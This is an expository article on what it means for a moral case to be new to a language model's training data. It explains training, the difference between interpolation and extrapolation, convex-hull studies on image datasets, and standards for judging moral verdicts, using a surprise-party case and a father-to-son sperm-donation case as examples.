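# Whether New Moral Cases Fall Inside or Outside a Language Model's Training Data

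## What does it mean to call a moral case new to a model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them moral questions, such as whether to keep a friend's secret or whether a fertility clinic should agree to an unusual request. The answer usually contains a verdict, which is a judgment that an act is right, wrong or permissible, and often some reasons. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the Ethicist column in the *New York Times*.

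A model that gives good verdicts on common moral questions may only be reproducing the usual answers, since people have written about those questions at length and models learn from what people write. The obvious check is to pose a case unlike anything in the model's training data and see whether its verdict is still good. But "unlike" can mean several things, and the same case can be new in one sense and familiar in another.

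### How a model comes to give moral verdicts

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. One common method keeps "beautiful" whole but splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den" (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, *Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). Each token then becomes a vector, a list of numbers that can be read as the coordinates of a point. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. For example, "coffee" and "tea" both appear near "drink", "sip" and "brew", so their points lie close together. In current models the vector also depends on the rest of the passage, so "bank" gets one vector near "withdraw" and another near "river".

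A model computes such vectors at many successive stages, called layers. Researchers call these vectors activations and the space they lie in the representation space. A researcher can represent a whole moral case as a single point by taking the vector at the last token of the passage or by averaging the vectors of all its tokens, and can then measure the distance from that point to others.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses only text, taken from an enormous collection of books, websites and articles. At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The finished model can assign a probability to any passage by multiplying together the probabilities of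 its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The negative logarithm of that probability is the passage's surprisal, which is higher for less likely text.

Nothing in this training procedure refers to right and wrong. The model picks up moral content because people write constantly about fairness, blame and broken promises, and predicting their sentences well requires learning the patterns in them. In IBM's news feature *The AI ethics illusion*, several scholars say that what looks like moral reasoning in a chatbot is only the reproduction of those patterns. That is one interpretation, but the training procedure determines what the model is rewarded for and leaves open what internal process produces its predictions.

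After pretraining, developers usually train the model further on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, a second program learns to predict their marks, and developers adjust the model toward answers that the second program scores highly. This adjustment is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the method suits this purpose because people typically find it easier to recognize a good output than to produce one. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* lists it among the ways to align a model's output with chosen values, and adds that models remain brittle and inconsistent when those values conflict. A model's verdicts therefore have two sources, and a moral case missing from the books and websites used in pretraining may still have come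 up in the preference training.

### The training set and its source

A model's training set is the finite collection of texts it was trained on. Its training distribution is the wider source from which that collection is treated as a sample, much as a pollster's thousand voters are a sample of an electorate. If someone posts about a family quarrel on an advice forum the day after engineers copied the forum, the post is not in the training set, but it comes from the same source as thousands of posts that are.

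Machine learning has long relied on this difference. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the standard procedure, in which developers train a model on one set of examples and test it on unseen ones. A model that does well on the training set and badly on the test set has overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental features of its examples along with the general pattern. Both sets usually come from the same source, so a good test score is weak evidence of how the model will handle cases from elsewhere. A case is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source than the training data. For a language model, the source is a filtered mixture of much of the public web and a lot of other material, and nobody can write that distribution down. Anyone who calls a moral case out-of-distribution should therefore explain how they established that it differs from the training data.

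Fitting a line to data illustrates two further terms, interpolation and extrapolation. Suppose a doctor measures children between the ages of two and ten, finds that average height rises from about 86 to 138 centimeters, and draws a straight line through the points, which rises 6.5 centimeters a year. The line gives a height of 112 centimeters at age six, which is about right, and 268 centimeters at age thirty, which is far too tall. The estimate at six is an interpolation because six is within the range of ages the doctor measured, and the estimate at thirty is an extrapolation because thirty is outside that range.

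Mathematicians generalize the idea with the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains a set of points. It is also the set of all weighted averages of those points. On a line, the hull is the stretch between the lowest and highest points. If the ages in a dataset run from two to ten, six is inside the hull because it is half of two plus half of ten, and thirty is outside because no weighted average of those ages equals thirty. With two variables, the hull is the shape a rubber band makes when stretched around the points.

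A point inside the hull can be farther from the data than a point outside it. If the doctor had measured only two-year-olds and ten-year-olds, a six-year-old would be inside the hull but four years from the nearest measurement, while a child aged ten years and one month would be outside it but only a month away. With thousands of variables instead of one, nearly every new point may fall outside the hull, including points close to the data. Extrapolation can still be accurate. A line fitted to the volumes and weights of small pieces of iron would predict the weight of a large piece very well, whereas the height line fails at age thirty because people stop growing.

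### A familiar case and an unfamiliar one

A man tells his wife that he has to work late on Saturday, when he is actually hanging decorations for her surprise party. Lying to one's spouse is ordinarily wrong, but most people accept this lie because it is for her enjoyment and he will reveal it within hours. UAB Reporter uses the surprise party to show how the morality of an act depends on context, and contrasts it with the day of the week, which should make no difference to whether deceit is acceptable. Surprise parties like this come up often in conversation and fiction, so the ordinary text used to train a model very likely contains many examples.

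Julia Haas, a philosopher, and co-authors from Google DeepMind and several universities argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that acceptable moral answers are weak evidence of moral competence. In their unfamiliar case, a man donates sperm so that his infertile son and the son's wife can have a child. The donor is then both the child's genetic father and its grandfather, and the man who raises the child is also its half-brother. According to OKdiario's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press account of the paper, the researchers chose a situation that seldom appears in training data and that resembles incest at first sight, though the moral considerations differ. A model that treats the donation like incest may be reacting to words that usually accompany forbidden acts.

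The donation case resembles incest in its characters and vocabulary, which include a father, his son's wife, and a pregnancy. But incest is wrong because of sex between close relatives, pressure or abuse within a family, and the risk to a child whose parents share recent ancestors. In the donation case nobody has sex, and the wife and her father-in-law are not related by blood. In their Stanford lecture *Moral evaluations*, Jared Moore and David Gottlieb show which features matter by telling the story in two versions. In one, the father insists on intercourse and asks the wife to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and the explicit consent of all parties. From here on, "the insemination case" means the clinic version.

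Even the clinic version raises moral questions. The ethics committee of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) issued an opinion on relatives who donate eggs or sperm. As BioEdge, a bioethics news site, summarizes it, the committee rejects a father's donation to his own daughter, even if she uses another woman's egg, because the arrangement simulates an incestuous union. It is less opposed to a father's donation to his son's wife, and whether it finds that acceptable depends on her attitude. It also worries about whether people who depend on one another can freely consent. Live Science's *Family Ties* adds that the society discourages using sperm from men over 40 because of a greater chance of genetic defects. A man with a married son is often older than that.

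The case is rare in public text but does appear there, which complicates the description of it as one that training data seldom contain. ASRM's opinion, *Family Members as Gamete Donors or Gestational Carriers*, mentions a father who provides sperm to his infertile son, and Live Science reported on father-to-son donation as a public controversy. Outsiders can check whether a particular model trained on any of these pages only if the developer has opened the training text to inspection.

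### What counts as a correct verdict

Claiming that a model fails on new cases requires a standard for judging its verdicts wrong. The doctor can check the height line's predictions with a tape measure, but moral tests can only measure agreement with a panel of ordinary people, with experts, or with a stated theory or rule.

The most common standard is agreement with ordinary people. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, find that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments. This standard works well where people agree and poorly where they don't. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared model and human judgments on detailed real-life dilemmas and found that models matched people in high-consensus cases but were worse at capturing the spread of opinion in divided ones. In a divided case, it isn't obvious whether a correct answer would give the majority's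 verdict or report that people disagree.

Expert judgment is a second standard, and it can assess a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) score whether a model picks out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighs them, forms a coherent judgment and notices when it needs more information, with ethicists as the baseline. In the insemination case, the ASRM committee could serve as the experts. It holds that much depends on the wife's attitude, so by its standard a flat "this is incest, and wrong" would be a mistake. Someone who doubts that professional committees have special moral authority can reject both that standard and the result.

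A test can also fix a theory or a rule in advance and ask what follows from it. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) distinguishes reflecting people's moral priorities from working out what a given commitment requires in practice. Rules give sharper answers, but they apply only locally. In *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) took 168 articles from Chinese laws and regulations on reproduction, used a language model to turn them into questions, kept 986 after expert review, and tested eight models on them. An answer that contradicted the Chinese regulations counted as unsafe, so advice that would be lawful in another country could fail. The share of unsafe answers to the 906 open-ended questions ranged from 3.75% for the best model to 29.91% for the worst. A fine-tuned model scored the answers, with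 an accuracy of about 90% on regulatory compliance and 88% on the safety of the advice. Scoring errors can't explain the gap between the best and worst models, but the one-point gap between the top two means little.

MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview of the field, notes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do. Results also depend on how the questions are asked. RIET Lab tested whether twelve models could apply a moral principle step by step and traced a large share of the low scores to output format and task framing.

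Some researchers avoid the problem by testing for stability. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) changes details that should make no moral difference and checks whether the model still identifies the same moral features. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) looks for structural conditions that need no human baseline. Instability of this kind is good evidence that something is wrong, but stability is weaker evidence that a model judges well, since a model that condemned every sperm donation would be perfectly stable. To show that verdicts get worse on new cases, researchers therefore still need to judge new and familiar cases against the same panel, body of experts or rule.

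### Definitions of novelty, and what they have to do

Under the loosest definition, a case is new when its exact wording occurs nowhere in the training set. Under a geometric definition, it is new when it lies outside the convex hull of the training points. One can also measure distance in the model's representation space and call a case new when it lies far from the training texts. A fourth option is to search the training set and call a case new when nothing there matches it in wording or meaning. Under a fifth definition, a case is new when it combines features that each occur in training but never together. For example, sperm donation, a father-in-law and full consent might each appear in training but never in the same case.

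For any of these to turn "a genuinely new moral case" into something testable, it has to meet four requirements.

1. It must count some cases as new and others as not new. If everything comes out new, there are no familiar cases to compare with, and the claim that models do worse on new ones has no content. The exact-wording definition comes close to failing here, since a change of names and a few other details in the surprise-party story is enough to produce a text that probably nobody has written before.

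2. It must be computable before anyone scores the model's verdicts. A researcher who looks at the errors first, and then finds something unusual about each, has made the claim true by construction. Selecting cases because they trip up existing models is a milder form of the same mistake. It is a good way to find faults, but it cannot show that novelty caused them.

3. It must predict worse verdicts once human disagreement is accounted for. Unusual cases are often ones on which people split, and a split lowers scores on its own. Suppose a panel divides 95 to 5 on the surprise party and 55 to 45 on the insemination. A model that always returned the majority's verdict would agree with a randomly chosen panelist 95% of the time on the party and 55% of the time on the insemination, with no failure to generalize anywhere. The fair comparison is between new and familiar cases on which people divide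 equally.

4. It must respond to moral differences and not to wording. Moving the surprise party from Saturday to Sunday, or retelling it in formal prose, should leave its novelty where it was. Moore and Gottlieb's two stories pull the other way: they share a family, an infertile husband and a father who agrees to help, and they differ in sex, secrecy and consent. A measure that places those two stories side by side because they share so many words would treat a case of consent as a near copy of a case of betrayal.

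## Is almost every new input outside the convex hull of the training data?

Under the geometric definition, a new point lies inside the convex hull if it is a weighted average of the training points, which a computer can check. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, applied this definition to image datasets that researchers commonly use to train and test classifiers. They concluded that in a space of more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost surely lies outside the hull of any dataset that current computers can handle. If they are right, the models people use every day extrapolate nearly all the time, even when they answer correctly.

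This went against a common view of neural networks, which include language models. On that view, a network works well because it interpolates between its training examples, and it gets worse on inputs farther from them. Researchers also say a model "interpolates" if it reproduces every training example without error, but Balestriero and colleagues don't use the word in that sense. Their claim is only about whether new inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data.

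### Which dimension counts

The dimension of a dataset can be defined in more than one way. Its ambient dimension is the number of coordinates that record each point, so a picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie. Balestriero and colleagues add the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the data, which they write d*. For a circle on a flat sheet of paper in a room, the ambient dimension is three, d* is two, and the intrinsic dimension is one, because a single angle locates any point on the circle.

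New inputs may fall outside the convex hull of the training data even if the data occupy a surface with few dimensions, as people often say photographs and sentences do when replying to worries about high dimensions. A circle, for example, has only one dimension. Joining three or more points on it, up to any finite number, gives a polygon, and every other point on the circle lies outside that polygon. With a million training points spread evenly around the circle, a new one would be very close to its neighbors and would still count as extrapolation.

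Balestriero and colleagues tested this by simulation. They drew N training points at random, drew one more, checked whether it fell inside the hull, and repeated this 500,000 times for each setting. They began with Gaussian data, in which every coordinate independently follows a bell curve. The number of training points needed for the new point to have an even chance of falling inside the hull grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. A blog post also titled *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, which explains and reruns the simulations, gives about 10 points in two dimensions and more than 250 in seven.

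Next they took points from a single curve that winds through all the dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is always one, yet the amount of data needed for interpolation still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. They then placed four-dimensional Gaussian data on a flat space inside a larger one, and adding dimensions to the larger space did not change the amount needed. So d* determines how much data interpolation requires, and a low intrinsic dimension does not reduce that amount if the data lie on a surface that curves through all the dimensions.

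### Images inside and outside the hull

The same team then tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small color photographs) and ImageNet (a million larger photographs). They reduced each image to a central patch or a blurred, shrunken copy, and measured the share of test images inside the hull of the training images as the number of pixels grew. The share fell exponentially and became negligible well before the patches or copies reached the size of a full image. The largest ones they plotted had 147 coordinates, 19% of the number in an MNIST image and less than 1% of the number in an ImageNet image.

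A defender of interpolation can object to testing raw pixels, since a network first turns an image into a more useful vector. Balestriero and colleagues repeated the count in representation space. They used ResNet-18, an image-recognition network that turns each picture into 512 numbers, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random. They tested the network both before any training and after training on ImageNet. For comparison, they also multiplied the raw pixels by random weights to get 512 numbers. The table gives the percentage of test images that fell inside the hull.

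| Images | Space | 10 numbers kept | 20 kept | 30 kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | random projection of pixels | 83 | 12 | 0 |
| MNIST | untrained network | 94 | 21 | 0 |
| MNIST | trained network | 95 | 52 | 14 |
| CIFAR | random projection of pixels | 89 | 41 | 15 |
| CIFAR | untrained network | 88 | 23 | 0 |
| CIFAR | trained network | 92 | 21 | 0 |
| ImageNet | random projection of pixels | 81 | 48 | 22 |
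| ImageNet | untrained network | 91 | 30 | 3 |
| ImageNet | trained network | 90 | 26 | 1 |

Some entries are rough estimates. The 52% for MNIST in the trained network has a margin of 17 points either way, and the 14% beside it has a margin of 12. But the general pattern is clear. Most test images are inside the hull when each image is represented by 10 numbers, and few or none are with 30. The full vector has 512 numbers.

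### Why the hull runs out of room

To see why this pattern occurs, suppose the data are Gaussian, and each of the d coordinates has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Take a new point x, draw a line from the center of the cloud through x, and measure how far each training point reaches along that line. If none reaches as far as x, then x is outside the hull, because every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, and an average never exceeds the largest number that goes into it.

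Along any single line, a Gaussian cloud looks like an ordinary bell curve. The chance that one given training point reaches as far as x is therefore the normal tail probability beyond |x|, the length of x. The chance that at least one of N points does so is at most N times as large:

P(x lies inside the hull) ≤ N × Q(|x|)

Here Q(r) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds r. The squared length of x is a sum of d squared coordinates that each average one, so a typical new point has a length of about √d. In 100 dimensions it lies ten standard deviations out in its own direction, and a training point almost never gets that far in a direction chosen independently of it. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (Brazitikos, Giannopoulos and Pafis, 2022) gives a similar bound for a much wider family of distributions.

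The next table gives the formula's results for a new point of typical length, with 50,000 training points (the size of CIFAR's training set) and with a trillion.

| Dimensions | Typical length | Tail probability | Ceiling, 50,000 points | Ceiling, a trillion points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.47 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.19 | none (above 1) |
| 30 | 5.48 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.001 | none (above 1) |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹² |

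These ceilings are too low for new points in general, because points shorter than √d are more likely to fall inside the hull. Averaging over all possible lengths of a Gaussian point raises the ceiling for 50,000 points to about 46% in 20 dimensions and about 6% in 30. For a trillion points in 100 dimensions, the ceiling rises to roughly three in 100,000, which is far above the table's figure but still negligible.

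The CIFAR results are consistent with this. In the trained network, 21% of the images fell inside the hull with 20 numbers and none did with 30, both below the averaged ceilings. The MNIST results for the trained network are above the ceilings but within their wide margins. The clear exception is the random projection of CIFAR pixels, where 15% of test images fell inside with 30 numbers. Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the ceiling need not hold for them. Washed-out pictures probably lie near the middle of the cloud, surrounded by brighter and darker ones.

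An upper bound on a probability is uninformative when it exceeds one, so the trillion-point column also needs a lower bound. Brazitikos and colleagues quote one. For a trillion Gaussian points, it puts at least 98% of new points inside the hull in 20 dimensions and around 80% or more in 30. They also put the switch from "almost all outside" to "almost all inside" for Gaussian data at about e^(d/2) training points, where d is the number of dimensions. By that formula, a trillion points is enough for about 55 dimensions, and each tenfold increase in data adds fewer than five. The internal vectors of a large language model have thousands of dimensions, far more than 55.

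None of this depends on the bell curve. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020) proved in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* that for log-concave distributions on convex shapes, including uniform distributions, the number of points required for the hull to fill a significant share of the volume grows at least exponentially with the dimension d. The exact number depends on the shape. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), exponentially many points are enough for a cube or a simplex (the counterpart of a triangle in many dimensions), while a ball requires roughly d^(d/2).

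### The theorem of Bárány and Füredi

Balestriero and colleagues support their claim with a theorem they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). As they state it, N points and one new point are drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that the new point lies inside the convex hull of the N points tends to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points.

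Bárány and Füredi's theorem is about whether all N points are corners of their own convex hull, rather than whether a new point falls outside it. For points scattered uniformly in a d-dimensional ball, they almost surely all are when N is slightly below 2^(d/2), and almost surely not all are when N is somewhat above it.

Only half of the cited version follows from that. If all the points are corners, each one lies outside the hull of the others. A new point from the same ball is in the same position, so it also lies outside, and too few points does mean extrapolation. But when N passes the threshold, at least one of the N points probably lies inside the hull of the rest, while the chance that any particular new point does may still be tiny. Similarly, among 23 people it is more likely than not that some pair shares a birthday, but a newcomer needs a room of 253 people for an even chance of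 sharing one with somebody there.

A new point needs far more training points than the cited theorem implies before it is likely to fall inside their convex hull. For the uniform ball, Brazitikos and colleagues put the threshold at about d^((d+1)/2), which is about 10¹⁰¹ in 100 dimensions. For Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, the threshold of e^(d/2) is about 5 × 10²¹. The embedding table also fits badly with the cited theorem. In 30 dimensions the theorem puts the threshold at about 1,100 points, yet in the trained network the convex hull of 50,000 training images contained none of the CIFAR test images. That comparison is loose, since the theorem describes a limit and the images don't fill a ball. The larger thresholds still support the paper's conclusion that interpolation is rare in high dimensions.

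### What the definition does to text

Balestriero and colleagues measured images. Applying their definition to a moral case requires turning the case into coordinates, most literally by one-hot coding. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a text is exactly 100 tokens long. Each position in the text gets 50,000 coordinates, one for each token in the vocabulary. The coordinate for the token at that position is one and the rest are zero, so the whole text becomes a list of five million numbers, 100 of which are ones.

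Suppose a new text is a weighted average of some training texts, each with a positive weight. Wherever the new text has a one, the average must equal one, and an average of zeros and ones equals one only if every number in it is a one. Each of those training texts therefore has the same token as the new text at all 100 positions, so it is an exact copy. A text can lie inside the hull only if the training set already contains it. This also holds for texts of different lengths, since blank tokens can pad the shorter ones.

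More data can't fix this. If a training set contained every possible string of 100 tokens except one, the missing string would still lie outside the hull. With this coding, the geometric definition is therefore equivalent to the exact-wording definition. It treats moving the surprise party from Saturday to Sunday the same way as replacing the clinic with intercourse in the insemination case, since either change makes a new case.

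Balestriero and colleagues built an artificial dataset with the same property, the corners of a cube in eight or more dimensions, where every corner lies outside the hull of the others. When they plotted it in two dimensions using eight popular methods, many corners appeared to be surrounded by the rest. Two-dimensional plots of moral cases from a model's representation space are likely to have the same distortion, so a case that looks surrounded in the plot may be outside the hull in the space itself.

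A language model starts from one-hot codes, but the activations it computes from them place texts with similar meanings near each other. The convex hull of the activations therefore differs from the hull of the one-hot codes. Bonnasse-Gahot, replying to Balestriero and colleagues, argues that networks do interpolate in the space they learn.

### How far outside the hull the images lie

Rescaling a coordinate for all the points does not change which of them are inside the hull. A direction in which the data barely vary therefore counts as much as any other, and a few hundred directions of faint noise would be enough to put almost every new point outside, though too slightly to notice. So it matters how far outside the hull test images are.

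Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, measured how far test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lie from the convex hull of the training images. For each test image, he computed the closest weighted average of training images. The distance between the two is the test image's distance from the hull. Every test image in both datasets lay outside the hull.

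Every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, but the distances are moderate. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that they range from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter, with an average of 10%. The diameter, the distance between the two points of the hull farthest from each other, is 13,621 units. The average test image is about 1,360 units outside the hull, and the farthest is about 3,500. For comparison, two training images are on average 4,838 units apart, and the closest pair is 701 units apart. Yousefzadeh also found every test image outside the hull when images were represented by the 64 numbers a trained network computes just before it chooses a category.

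He then compared the images with random data of the same size, which also fell outside the hull but much farther out. He describes images with shuffled pixels as orders of magnitude farther out, which can't be right. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a typical random image lies only about 4,100 units from the average image, which is itself inside the hull. Its distance to the hull is therefore at most about three times that of a real photograph. A threefold gap still supports his point that test photographs resemble the training photographs much more than arbitrary points do.

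Moving an image into the hull can make it harder to classify. Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the hull, and a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements are blends of a few dozen photographs, so vague that people would struggle to classify them too. Under the hull definition, though, the network extrapolates on the clear originals and not on these blends.

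In some datasets, many new inputs fall inside the hull. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also examined a credit-risk dataset from the company FICO, which has far fewer variables than an image. They held out a fifth of it for testing, and 54% of those cases fell outside the hull, by an average of only 1.5% of the hull's diameter. Simple models do as well as deep networks on this dataset, and they suggest that deep networks have an advantage when a task requires real extrapolation. This is a conjecture, because they compare only two datasets in detail, and those differ in many other ways.

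### Is extrapolation harmless, or is the definition wrong?

These results can be read to mean that extrapolation is normal. Balestriero and colleagues reason that if current models almost always extrapolate, and some outperform people, then extrapolation need not be avoided and is not a sign of poor performance. Yousefzadeh doubts that even a young child recognizes a car by interpolating between remembered cars. Yousefzadeh and Mollick note that psychologists have long studied how people extend learned patterns beyond the examples they saw, and treat this as an ordinary part of learning.

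The other reading is that the convex hull is the wrong way to define interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues agree, and they end by calling for geometric definitions of interpolation and extrapolation that better match how well models perform on new data.

The two readings agree on the facts, but the harmless-extrapolation reading still needs a new definition. Yousefzadeh separates moderate extrapolation within the scope of the training data from extrapolation beyond that scope. A network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently label a handwritten digit as a cat, which no one would call harmless. The convex hull can't be used to distinguish the digit from an ordinary test photograph, since both lie outside it. The distinction therefore depends on what "scope" means, and Yousefzadeh concedes that drawing an exact line between the regions is not easy.

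Language models probably do extrapolate successfully every day in the hull sense, but this doesn't show that they can manage unfamiliar moral cases. Even a reworded surprise party counts as extrapolation in that sense, so success there is no evidence about the insemination case. The pessimist's argument, that models only interpolate and must therefore fail on anything new, has the same weakness.

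### The hull definition against the four requirements

The hull definition fails to sort cases into new and not new. If text is encoded as one-hot vectors, everything except an exact copy of a training example is new. In a representation space, the answer depends on how many coordinates the researcher keeps. For the trained network, the share of CIFAR images inside the hull fell from 92% to none as the number of coordinates rose from 10 to 30, though the network and images stayed the same. The definition can divide cases that have few variables, as it does with the FICO data, but a few variables don't describe a moral case written in ordinary prose.

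The convex hull test does better at being computable before anyone scores a verdict, because the calculation doesn't use the model's answers. But it is hard to run in practice because it needs every training point. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the search was slow enough that Yousefzadeh fed in the training set piece by piece. The equivalent for a language model would involve the activations for trillions of tokens, from texts that outsiders usually can't obtain.

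A definition that puts nearly every new input outside the hull cannot help predict which verdicts will be worse, and it takes no account of human disagreement. Distance from the hull is more promising, because it varies from case to case. Yousefzadeh and Mollick cite experiments by Webb and colleagues (2020), who trained networks on pictures of simple objects that varied in brightness, size and position, and found that performance tended to fall as distance from the hull grew. Those pictures varied along a few known dimensions, but nobody has a comparable list of dimensions for moral cases.

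The one-hot version responds to wording and ignores moral differences, since every change of wording counts equally. Distance from the hull may do better or worse, depending on the space. In pixel space, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that the CIFAR-10 test images farthest from the hull were mostly very white or very black, whatever they showed. In the last hidden layer of a trained network, the farthest images may instead be those with little resemblance to anything in the training set.

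## Do models interpolate in the space they learn?

According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data, including language, lie on manifolds with far fewer dimensions than the space used to represent them. A manifold is a space that looks flat close up, such as a smooth curve or the surface of a ball. François Chollet explains the hypothesis in *Fundamentals of machine learning*, a chapter of his textbook on neural networks, using MNIST's images of handwritten digits. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible shades each, which allows 256^784 different images. Almost all of them look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like digits. The digits also form a connected set, because a person can turn a 3 into an 8 through many small changes that each leave something digit-like.

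Chollet, who created the Keras neural network library, thinks that networks learn an approximation of this manifold and interpolate along it. This is different from taking weighted averages. Averaging the pixels of two digits usually produces a smudge, while a point halfway between them along the manifold is still a digit.

Interpolating this way only helps with inputs close to the training examples, and Chollet calls this local generalization. He contrasts it with the extreme generalization of people, who can cope with an unfamiliar city on the first day because they reason and use abstractions. A network needs training data that cover the manifold densely, especially near the boundaries between categories. If he is right, the insemination case is hard for a language model, since it lies near the boundary between forbidden and permitted acts and few texts describe it.

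Chollet's view has had mixed success as a prediction. In 2017, Keras Blog's *The limitations of deep learning* claimed that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working code, which language models now do every day. A later forum post, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, reports his view that language models could not adapt to novelty unless they were combined with something like a search procedure. He considered ARC-AGI the only benchmark that tested for this ability. The ARC Prize Foundation's "Claude Opus 5" (July 2026) verified a score of 97.5% for that model on the benchmark's first version. Yet Manning's summary of the third-edition chapter *Fundamentals of machine learning* still limits deep learning models to inputs "very close to what they've seen during training".

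Nobody can refute the claim that models only interpolate unless it specifies a space and a way to measure distance in it. Otherwise, a defender can always say that a success must have been close to something in the training set.

### Inside along the curve, outside the straight line

Suppose a training set has two points on a circle of radius 1, at 0 and 90 degrees, and a new point is at 45 degrees. If the angle is the only coordinate, the new point is inside the hull of the training points because 45 is between 0 and 90. In x-y coordinates, the training points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight segment between them, with its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). The new point is at about (0.71, 0.71), which is outside the hull.

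In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answers Balestriero and colleagues with an example of two artificial neurons. Each responds most strongly at one position on a line and more weakly farther away. As the position moves along the line, the pair of responses traces a curve, so the responses to a position between two training positions fall off the straight segment that joins the responses to those two. Keeping a random selection of the numbers in a network's layer, as Balestriero and colleagues did, does not straighten the curve. He concludes that a researcher has to find the coordinates of the surface first and look for a hull there, rather than in the layer's numbers.

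To find them, Bonnasse-Gahot used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck. The numbers in the bottleneck serve as an input's coordinates on the surface. His procedure had three steps:

1. He trained networks to classify MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and then froze them. Some were simple layered networks of different widths, others were convolutional networks (a type designed for images) of different depths, and all had 128 numbers in the last layer before the decision.
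2. He trained autoencoders to reproduce those 128 numbers for the training images, using bottlenecks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 numbers.
3. He replaced the 128 numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the frozen network still classified test images. If accuracy did not drop, the bottleneck had kept enough information.

He checked the method on artificial data with a known number of dimensions. Accuracy matched the original network's once the bottleneck reached that number of dimensions, and then stayed level.

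For the real images, a bottleneck of eight numbers was enough to match the original accuracy, and sometimes four were enough. The better networks needed fewer. With bottlenecks of two, four or eight, almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and with sixteen, about half did. These networks therefore interpolate by the hull definition.

The hull result follows almost automatically from the small bottleneck. For Gaussian data in eight dimensions, the threshold from the previous section, e^(d/2), is only about 55 training points, and these datasets have at least 50,000. The main finding is that eight numbers are enough to sort images into ten categories. A language model has to predict the next word of any text, and nothing in this experiment suggests that eight numbers would be enough for that.

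### Distance did better than the hull

With sixteen numbers, some test images were inside the hull and others outside, so Bonnasse-Gahot could check whether that affected the network's accuracy. For each test image, he recorded whether it was inside the hull, how far it was from the nearest training image, and whether the network classified it correctly. He then used logistic regression to estimate how each of the first two changed the odds of a correct answer.

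Distance from the training set was the main factor. The network was more likely to classify a test image correctly if the image was closer to the training set, both inside and outside the hull. Being inside the hull also raised the odds of a correct answer in the example he shows in most detail, but not reliably across the other networks and datasets. He compares the factors by z-values, which measure how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is, so we can't tell from them how many errors distance explains.

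The link between distance and errors was strongest in the best networks. For some distance measures, it did not hold in the simple layered networks trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly. Bonnasse-Gahot treats this as support for his account that networks generalize well by placing new images close to the right training images. It also suggests that distance is least useful for warning of errors in bad models, where a warning would matter most.

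One of his three distance measures is the distance to the nearest training image of the correct category. Researchers could not use it on new moral cases, because they would have to know the correct verdict in advance to compute it.

Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, had reached a more favorable view of the hull. They used 109 public datasets, most likely small tables by today's standards, with between 2 and 3,758 variables. They divided each dataset into ten parts and tested three standard classifiers on each part after training them on the other nine. They then checked whether each test point lay inside the hull of the training points, using the original variables with no learned map. They had not chosen any of the test points for being unusual.

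All three classifiers did better inside than outside. Their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, were 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside for logistic regression, 0.85 and 0.76 for a support vector machine, and 0.88 and 0.82 for a random forest.

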